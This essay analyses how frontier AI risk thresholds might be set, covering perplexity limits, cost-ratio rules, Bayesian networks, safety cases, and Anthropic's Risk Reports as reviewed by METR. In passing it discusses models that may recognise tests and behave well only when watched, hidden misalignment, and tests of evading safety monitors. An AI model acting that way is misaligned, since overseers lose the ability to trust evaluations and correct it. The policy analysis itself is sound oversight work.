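Perplexity has some of the qualities that a cutoff fixed in advance needs. It is a single number computed on a fixed body of text, and testers do not have to elicit the model's best performance to measure it. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. The case for agreeing on a limit early is stronger now that the number is falling fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining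 loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

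First, loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability after all training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The last column of the table applies an invented limit that forbids any loss below 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Verdict with a limit of 0.89 |
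|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | blocked |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's explanation is that a model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a high loss may be capable too. A model could therefore pass the limit and still be too capable to be safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that the pretraining results of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models were almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. It would have more effect now that pretraining is improving again.

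Kaplan's second objection is that labs could make the number worse without making the model weaker. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports his view that labs would lose almost nothing by doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to use the letter Z would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate design choices.

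Even honest labs would need to measure loss in a common unit. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token, as Davidmanheim points out. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

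The third drawback is that if a limit covers only pretraining, labs will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards), and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

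Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a score for capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the dangers more closely than loss does, but at least one would be harder to turn into a firm limit. Anthropic had to redefine its threshold for accelerated research twice in 2026. Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the labs to verify the figures. He links the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a lab would wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. The length of that wait can be fixed in advance even if the score that identifies such a model is still disputed.

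### If the line can move

Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits" that can loosen as safety methods improve. As Constantin notes, they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

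A cutoff that moves after the score is known loses its statistical guarantee. Suppose the developer that clears models solving 18 tasks or fewer lets itself raise the cutoff by up to three tasks when a result is awkward. Its real rule is then to clear models that solve 21 or fewer, and the false-pass rate for a 50% model is 16% instead of 3.2%. If the shift has no limit, nobody can calculate the rate. Revising the cutoff between models does less damage, if the developer does it before testing the next one.

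Publishing a cutoff in advance helps outsiders even if the company later rewrites it, because they can compare the two versions. For example, readers with the earlier wording could see that Anthropic had changed its upper weapons threshold in May 2026. That exposure deters companies somewhat, though evidently not always. It works best for numerical cutoffs, because a company can reinterpret a phrase such as "significantly help" without changing the policy's wording.

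Changing cutoffs does the most damage to coordination, because a lab that expects its rivals to change the cutoff has little reason to stop at it. Pachocki's proposal partly addresses this by specifying in the agreement which milestone would allow the cutoff to change. That helps only if the milestone is precise. Otherwise the labs will argue about whether they have reached it, much as they now argue about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

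Physicists and geneticists have kept their strict cutoffs partly because no single research team can relax them to get its own result accepted. But AI developers write the policies that they must follow.

Larsen and colleagues would still support a perplexity limit, even a temporary one, if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. They accept that labs would keep discovering better training methods in the meantime, and that a lab could then advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed or broken. They think the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from that rapid advance outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. These tasks could allow the evaluators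 to reveal that a cutoff had been moved, but would not give them the power to prevent it.

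## The case for deriving cutoffs from the costs of error

Neyman and Pearson showed how to design a test with chosen error rates, but the designer still has to choose them. The 5% limit on false passes in the hacking test was a convention, and nothing about hacking justifies it. Some researchers accept cutoffs and want them fixed in advance, but would calculate them from the harm each kind of error does.

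### The cost-ratio rule

A developer has to decide whether to restrict a model or release it freely. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the developer knows. C1 is the cost of a false alarm, including lost revenue and lost benefits to users, and C2 is the cost of a false pass. Restricting is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C2. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

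p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to p > C1/(C1 + C2).

If a false pass and a false fail cost the same, the developer should restrict any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a false pass costs 99 times as much, the cutoff is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, probability of danger, and the developer should restrict even a model that is 98% likely to be harmless. The derivation assumes that the restriction works and that correct decisions cost nothing. The cutoff also differs by safeguard. If screening users' requests costs a tenth as much as withholding the model and prevents the same harm, the cutoff for screening is about 0.1%.

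To turn this probability into a cutoff on a score, the developer needs to know how common dangerous models are and how they score. In a simplified version of the hacking test, dangerous models have a true success rate of 60%, harmless ones have 40%, and one model in ten is dangerous. Each solved task multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.5, and each failed task divides them by 1.5. A score of 25 out of 50 leaves the probability of danger at 10%, while a score of 22 lowers it to just under 1%.

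| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false alarm | Restrict if probability of danger exceeds | Lowest score that leads to restriction | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 50% | 28 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 9 times | 10% | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 99 times | 1% | 23 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 20 | 0.1% | 55% |

The line is the probability that a particular model is dangerous, not an error rate. With a line of 1%, 1.6% of dangerous models still pass. Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 999 moves the cutoff by only eight tasks, and lowering the share of dangerous models from 10% to 1% moves it by three. A developer who knows these inputs only to within a factor of ten could still find a usable cutoff, provided the test separates dangerous from harmless models this well.

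### "Justify your alpha"

The same idea appeared in the dispute over p-values. Researchers conventionally set alpha, the type I error rate they accept, at 5%. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) responded to the proposal to lower it to 0.5%. Its 88 authors agreed that a universal 5% was undesirable but considered the replacement "equally arbitrary". They wanted researchers to choose an alpha for each study and defend it before collecting data, ideally using decision theory to weigh costs and benefits. The chosen alpha could be higher or lower than 5%.

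Lakens and colleagues pointed out trade-offs that a stricter universal standard would not take into account. Larger studies leave less money for replications, and they are hardest to carry out on people with rare conditions. In animal research, scientists must weigh the risk of a false positive against the number of animals they use. They also questioned the examples of genetics and physics. Geneticists use a tiny cutoff to correct for the huge number of tests they run at once, and their overall false-positive rate is still 5%. Some physicists have argued for a cutoff that depends on how surprising and how important a claim is.

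The evidence that a stricter cutoff would help was weaker than it looked. In a large project to replicate psychology experiments, 49% of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, against 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. But the difference has a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" under the reformers' own standard. Some findings in the second group had probably reached 0.05 through flexible analysis, so the gap may not be due entirely to the strength of the evidence.

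Mayo was among the signatories, which is consistent with her defence of error control, because a researcher who justifies an alpha in advance still cannot adjust it to fit the result. The proposal gives up a shared standard. Lakens and colleagues instead rely on other researchers to assess each justification, preferably before the study begins. They do not work through an example of the decision-theoretic calculation, so it is hard to tell from their paper how far two careful researchers might disagree about the costs of error.

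### Risk thresholds in other industries

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made the fullest early case for working backwards from harm to set cutoffs for AI. They proposed that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model could cause harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They observed that companies tended to consider whether an ability could cause a disaster without estimating how likely it was to do so, which could make a threshold too strict.

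Other industries show how such limits can work. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Dutch regulators are especially strict about large accidents. They allow a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely, as if the harm grew with the square of the number killed.

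But these industries have not agreed on a level of acceptable risk. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have derived them from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Shipping is an exception. Its regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per expected death, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. The method would suit AI less well, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

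### Expected harm from cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify this approach. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a successful attempt. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI.

In the example of ransomware attacks on large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. The authors assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed. The extra 5,000 attempts would do $12 billion of damage. The 60% is the model's success rate on the simulated company network, which the authors accept is not a direct measure of success in real crime.

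The added harm across ten types of attack comes to $67.9 billion a year, on top of a baseline of $500 billion. The authors then multiply the result by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model, with public access set at 1.

| Release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
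| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Staff only | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users varies because identity checks would exclude most petty criminals but few government hackers. The paper compares the totals with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. Only the last two forms of release are below that figure. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to bring public access below it.

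The $1 billion limit is a poor fit, as the paper partly acknowledges. The law applies it to a single incident, while the paper's totals add up a year of mostly small crimes. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. The estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated break-in. A strict $1 billion limit would therefore rule out ordinary public access to models whose abilities fall well short of companies' cyber thresholds.

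The cutoff Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on these dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the simulated break-in even once, within a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. They justify this cutoff on the grounds that models have gone from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. To guard against chance results, they also require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but any single success meets that condition. The larger risk is a false pass. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have no successes in ten attempts 35% of the time. A model that never succeeds in the test might also succeed with a larger computing budget, since performance was still rising at the highest budget tried.

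### Biology and AI research

For biological weapons, the same formula requires three numbers that nobody has observed. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, no one has measured how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualty count is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

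Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages, from planning to release, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and a later laboratory stage succeeds 1% of the time, perfect help with planning doubles the overall probability but cannot raise it above 1%. AI models help most with information, while the hardest stages have required materials and practical skill. This limit is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage and laboratory automation may make the practical stages easier.

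Existing tests do not measure the whole process well enough to fill the gap. Anthropic tested how much its models help people with such tasks and found improvements of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, just under a preset warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues therefore give no biological cutoff, but they describe the evidence that would justify one, chiefly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages.

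For automated AI research, they do not estimate harm, because faster progress could lead to harm in too many ways. Their rule applies when a model makes progress at least five times faster than a past trend for at least three months. They take the factor from the companies' thresholds. Five times the normal pace for three months gives 15 months' progress, a gain of 12 months. Anthropic's threshold of double the normal pace for a year gives the same gain.

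They tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. The gain works out to 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. The threshold was five times that trend, so the model would have had to gain about 30 points instead of 16 to cross it. They keep the past trend fixed because a baseline that included recent models would rise along with any steady acceleration and might never show a break. The rule is clear and outsiders can check it, but the factor of five is the smallest that the companies had already accepted, and nobody derived it from the consequences of crossing the threshold.

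### A Bayesian network in place of a score

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, object to cutoffs that treat a model as risky on one side of a fixed level and safe on the other. They propose estimating the probability of harm with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities that affect it. When new evidence arrives, a program recalculates all the probabilities.

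Jackson and colleagues use phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal information, as their example. A small network on the same subject could have four parts, with mostly invented numbers:

- The model can write expert-level phishing messages, with a probability of 30% before testing.
- It gets a high score on a writing test. An expert-level model does so 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time.
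- The target company has a strong email filter, with a probability of 60%. A strong filter stops three-quarters of the messages and a weak one stops none.
- An employee falls for the message. If it arrives, the probability is 54% for an expert-level message and 12% for an ordinary one. These two figures are click rates from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite.

Arrows run from the model's ability to the test score and the employee's response, and from the filter to the employee's response. Before the test, the probability that a message succeeds is 13.5%. A high score raises the probability that the model is an expert-level writer from 30% to 66%, and the probability that a message succeeds to 21.8%. If the developer then learns that the target has a strong filter, the probability of success drops to 9.9%. With a limit of 20% on that probability, the same test score would lead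 to a restriction if the filter's strength were unknown, but not if the filter were known to be strong.

The network makes it easy to see which assumptions matter. If weaker models got a high score 60% of the time instead of 20%, the same result would raise the probability of success to only 15.6%, which is under the limit, so the verdict would change. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to derive these probabilities from evaluation results. They would combine test data with expert estimates, as ecologists and maritime safety researchers have done where accidents are rare. The network also needs regular updating, because criminals and defenders both change their methods.

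Someone still has to choose the 20%. Jackson and colleagues call the definition of intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge". Their method moves the cutoff from a test score to a probability of harm, which is closer to what people care about but harder to measure.

### Guessed inputs

The most obvious objection is that such calculations can make guesses look more precise than they are. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameters as "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting estimates. They chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They cite no source for the exposure factors. For attacks on large companies, their two ways of estimating the success rate give 60% and 8.4%.

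Some of their conclusions can withstand errors of this size. The estimate for public access would have to be 68 times too high before the true figure fell below $1 billion. They also calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if defensive AI, which the estimate leaves out, cancelled all the added harm from common attacks. The estimate for vetted users is much less secure, because a true exposure a little over three times the assumed level would exceed the limit. They accept this and treat the result as a target for auditors to check.

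If a false pass were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the line would be about a one-in-a-million probability that the model is dangerous. In the simplified hacking test, the developer could then release only models that solved 10 tasks or fewer, and 99.8% of harmless models would fail to qualify. Anyone who believes that a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe on that scale will reach nearly the same decision whatever the test shows. People would then disagree about how large and how likely the catastrophe is, and a hacking test provides little evidence about either.

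### Whose losses count

The cutoff produced by the cost-ratio rule depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that withholding a harmless model would cost a company $1 billion, and that releasing a dangerous one would cause $99 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $1 billion. Counting only its own losses, the company should restrict the model if the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If it counted everyone's losses, the cutoff would be 1%. C1 should also include the benefits that users would lose if the model were withheld, which would raise the 1% cutoff.

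Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. But any limit gives a company a reason to estimate the risk as low, and a low estimate is hard to disprove when data are scarce. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

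A company can also lower its estimate by choosing a favourable baseline. If competitors' models already make an attack possible, it can argue that its own release adds almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by comparing each model with a world without AI, though that may overstate how much harm one company could prevent by withholding its model.

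### The costs implied by any cutoff

Defenders of this approach can reply that a developer who refuses to estimate the costs still acts on some view of them. In the simplified hacking test, a rule that restricts models scoring 25 or more makes sense only if a false pass costs between 9 and 20 times as much as a false alarm. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. An explicit estimate at least gives critics a particular number to dispute.

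While these estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and to set those thresholds using risk thresholds, expert judgement and other considerations. Companies would not base release decisions on the risk estimates alone. This is a substantial concession, because a company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given its own risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues would permit this if the capability had large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate.

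The cost-ratio rule is still useful when a test provides almost no evidence, as with Anthropic's quick biology tests. If the probability of danger was 10% before the test, it remains about 10% afterwards. That exceeds a probability threshold of 1%, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the score, as Anthropic did in 2025. If the only adequate safeguard were to stop work on the model, and stopping cost 100 times as much, the threshold would rise to about 50% and a 10% probability would no longer justify stopping. Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite depends partly on a judgement that acting alone would cost too much, but the company has not published a figure for that cost or for the cost of a false pass.

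## The case for graded evidence without a cutoff

If the right cutoff depends on the consequences of error, people who face different consequences need different cutoffs, and an evaluator who reports only a pass or fail has chosen one cutoff for all of them. Some statisticians conclude that the evaluator should not choose a cutoff. Evidence can be reported on a graded scale even if the person acting on it has only two options.

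Suppose a model solves 22 of the 50 tasks in the invented hacking test, which gives a 95% interval of 30% to 58% for its true success rate. A cloud company wants to offer the model to vetted customers. It could withdraw the model within minutes, so it only needs the whole interval to be below 60%, and it goes ahead. A research institute wants to publish the model's weights, which nobody could recall afterwards. It needs the whole interval to be below 40%, so it doesn't publish them.

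No single pass-fail verdict would serve both the institute and the cloud company. With a cutoff of 50%, the model passes, but so does a model that solved only 5 tasks, and the institute would want to treat the two differently. With a cutoff of 40%, the model fails, and the cloud company can't tell from the verdict whether it solved 22 tasks or 45.

Both organisations still use a cutoff, but each sets its own. Graded reporting is therefore compatible with the cost-ratio rule, with the evaluator supplying the evidence and the decision-maker the costs. The argument is weaker when a developer tests its own model, because the evaluator and the main decision-maker are then the same company. Even so, regulators, customers and rival developers have their own decisions to make, and an interval is more useful to them than a pass.

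### Retiring statistical significance

In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association said that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or policy decision "only on whether a p-value passes a specific threshold". This wording still allowed the cutoff to be one consideration among several. The association also wanted researchers to consider the study's design, the quality of the measurements, evidence from elsewhere and the assumptions behind the analysis.

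McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, quoted that principle with approval and went further. They objected that a result must reach p < 0.05 before researchers ask whether the mechanism is plausible, whether the data are good or what consequences an error would have. They would keep the p-value as a continuous number but give it no priority over these other factors.

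Removing the cutoff would not be enough for them, because they doubt that p-values measure anything very useful. In medicine and the social sciences, the usual hypothesis of exactly zero effect and no systematic error is nearly always false, so evidence against it is of little interest. This objection has less force in the hacking test, where a true success rate of at least 50% is plausible. They also object that a small p-value shows that at least one assumption may be wrong, but not which one. This objection does apply to the hacking test, because a low score may come from a weak model or from testers who gave a strong model poor tools.

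They also pointed out that if the cutoff were lowered to 0.005 for new discoveries only, the same evidence could be judged differently depending on which study came first. Suppose two studies of the same effect give p-values of 0.003 and 0.03. If the study with the p-value of 0.003 comes first, it counts as a discovery and the other confirms it. In the reverse order, the first study fails to establish a discovery and the second does not count as a successful replication.

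As a replacement, McShane and colleagues suggested that journal reviewers rate each factor numerically and that editors publish the weight they give to each. An editor could then accept a careful paper on an important question with a p-value of 0.2, and nobody would take a p-value of 0.001 as proof of the author's preferred theory. McShane and colleagues declined to offer a template because they expected researchers to follow it as mechanically as they had followed the old rule.

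For business and regulatory decisions, they preferred to calculate costs and benefits, and they accepted that a cutoff on the result can make sense. For example, a firm might send an expensive offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit. On such decisions, they differ little from people who would derive cutoffs from the costs of error.

In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blakeley McShane called in *Nature* for scientists to stop using the term "statistically significant". They were willing to keep p-values, but asked researchers to report them exactly and to discuss the whole range of values in the confidence interval, which they proposed to rename a "compatibility interval". A developer who followed this advice with the hacking test would have to explain what a true success rate of 58% would mean for safety, even though the model had solved fewer than half the tasks.

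McShane and colleagues admitted that institutions often reward the opposite behaviour, and they had no solution. Researchers who are open about uncertainty in a funding proposal may lose to others who promise a clear result.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which combine several sorts of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Safety cases usually divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each separately.

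In the hacking example, the cloud company's main claim might be that offering the model to vetted customers will not noticeably increase break-ins. It could support this with three smaller claims: the model usually fails at long attacks, the company's monitoring catches most attempts, and its identity checks keep out most criminals. The score of 22 out of 50 is relevant only to the first. If a later model scored 30, the company could try to compensate with better monitoring or stricter checks, but it would have to show that these worked. If the decision depended only on whether the score passed a cutoff, these improvements would not count.

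AI makes such arguments harder to complete. Unlike an aircraft's designers, an AI developer has no precise specification to work from and discovers many of a model's abilities only after training. There is often no established standard of safe performance, so the developer argues that the model is no worse than some existing system, which may never have had a safety certificate. Lee and colleagues point out that another company may also update the underlying model after an organisation has completed its safety case.

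A safety case can contain cutoffs, and Lee and colleagues include a reusable pattern for decisions based on them. But whoever writes the case has to defend the cutoff as part of the argument, where a reviewer can challenge it.

### How a risk report reaches a decision

Anthropic's Risk Reports apply much the same method to all of the company's models at once. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They concluded that the risk of misalignment contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Under a pass-fail cutoff,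 both estimates might well have passed, which would have hidden the increase.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview drew on evidence as varied as experience with earlier models, monitoring of training and an assessment of abilities such as keeping secrets. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Four weaker claims support it, each describing such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

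Four modest claims add up to a strong one only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the probability of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each of four findings is four times as likely for a sound model as for a misaligned one. Together, four independent findings reduce the probability to about 0.4%, but if all four share a weakness that makes them amount to one finding, they reduce it only to 20%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could create such a weakness, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Verbal ratings make it hard for readers to see how much overlap was allowed for.

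Anthropic's policy sets out how the company gets from the argument to an action:

1. Staff experts assess the risk that remains from each threat once safeguards are in place, and then the overall risk.
2. They explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and why.
3. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
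5. If the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's oversight trust must also approve the report.

The policy's final step compares risk with benefit, as the cost-ratio rule does, but nobody has to put a number on either. The policy also doesn't require any particular action when a rating is "low" rather than "very low". Axios reported that when the rating rose in August, Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger internal model called Model 2 but was not slowing its development work in general.

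### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research remained numerical, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and in 2026 the company came close to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what the company wrote that August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

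METR then made its own estimate from Anthropic's scores on a general index of ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

With a range that wide, people could reach different verdicts from much the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research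 right now* (2026) judged from METR's findings that the company had already met it. The interval describes the situation better than any of these verdicts, since a pace of 1.9 calls for nearly the same preparations as a pace of 2.1.

### Who can check the judgement

The main objection to this approach is that outsiders cannot audit an all-things-considered judgement, which favours whoever writes it. A company that wants to release a model chooses the evidence, weighs it and picks the adjective that summarises the result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

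Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy, from February 2026, gives the objection some support. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with the survey:

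- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the probability was 1% and one who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer.
- Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic questioned those five again but not the other eleven, so the follow-up was more likely to lower the apparent risk than to raise it.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

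METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Most of that use had not yet happened when Anthropic released the model. The first fault is itself a case of dichotomising, and METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting employees give any percentage.

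The episode also shows that external review can catch errors. METR obtained the survey questions, found the inaccurate statement and published its criticism, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It kept the same right over a review of the August report's misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything in either case.

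Access improved that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its results. The team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff and examined internal data for its study of accelerated research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

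An outside body can also write the assessment, so that the company doesn't choose the wording. METR tried this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study still depended on the four companies' willingness to take part.

Defenders of graded evidence can also reply that a cutoff does not remove judgement. McShane and colleagues point out that researchers can get different p-values from the same data by choosing different models or excluding different cases. METR's estimates of acceleration also varied with the method. A company free to choose its method after seeing the data could have reported 1.1 or 2.9, depending on which side of 2 it preferred. Fixing the method in advance would prevent this, but so would publishing the results of every reasonable method. Critics can at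 least see which choices to dispute when the reasoning is published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits having wrongly doubted the value of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself. Still, the August report was 186 pages long, and few people will check an argument of that length.

Records of past decisions provide a slower check. Anthropic's policy requires the company to reassess in each Risk Report whether its decisions to use new models internally since the last report still look reasonable given later information. The company must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases, which oversight bodies could use to compare systems and trace changes over time.

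Such records would be more useful if they contained probabilities, because readers can't check a phrase like "very low" against how often the predicted events happen. If a company gives a 5% chance to each of twenty separate events, such as a model crossing a particular threshold within six months, about one of them should happen. If six happen, the company has been far too confident.

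## What is lost when a score becomes a verdict

A record of past decisions is also harder to learn from if it contains only passes and fails. Suppose a regulator has data on several dozen released models and wants to know whether their capability scores predicted the harm they later caused. If the developers reported only verdicts, the regulator can still look for a relationship but will usually find a weaker one than it would have found with the scores.

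### How much a split discards

The size of the loss depends mainly on where the cutoff is. Assume that the scores, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, are normally distributed, and that harm rises linearly with the score, apart from random noise. Let z be the cutoff on that scale and p the share of models above it. The verdict is 1 for a model above the cutoff and 0 for one below.

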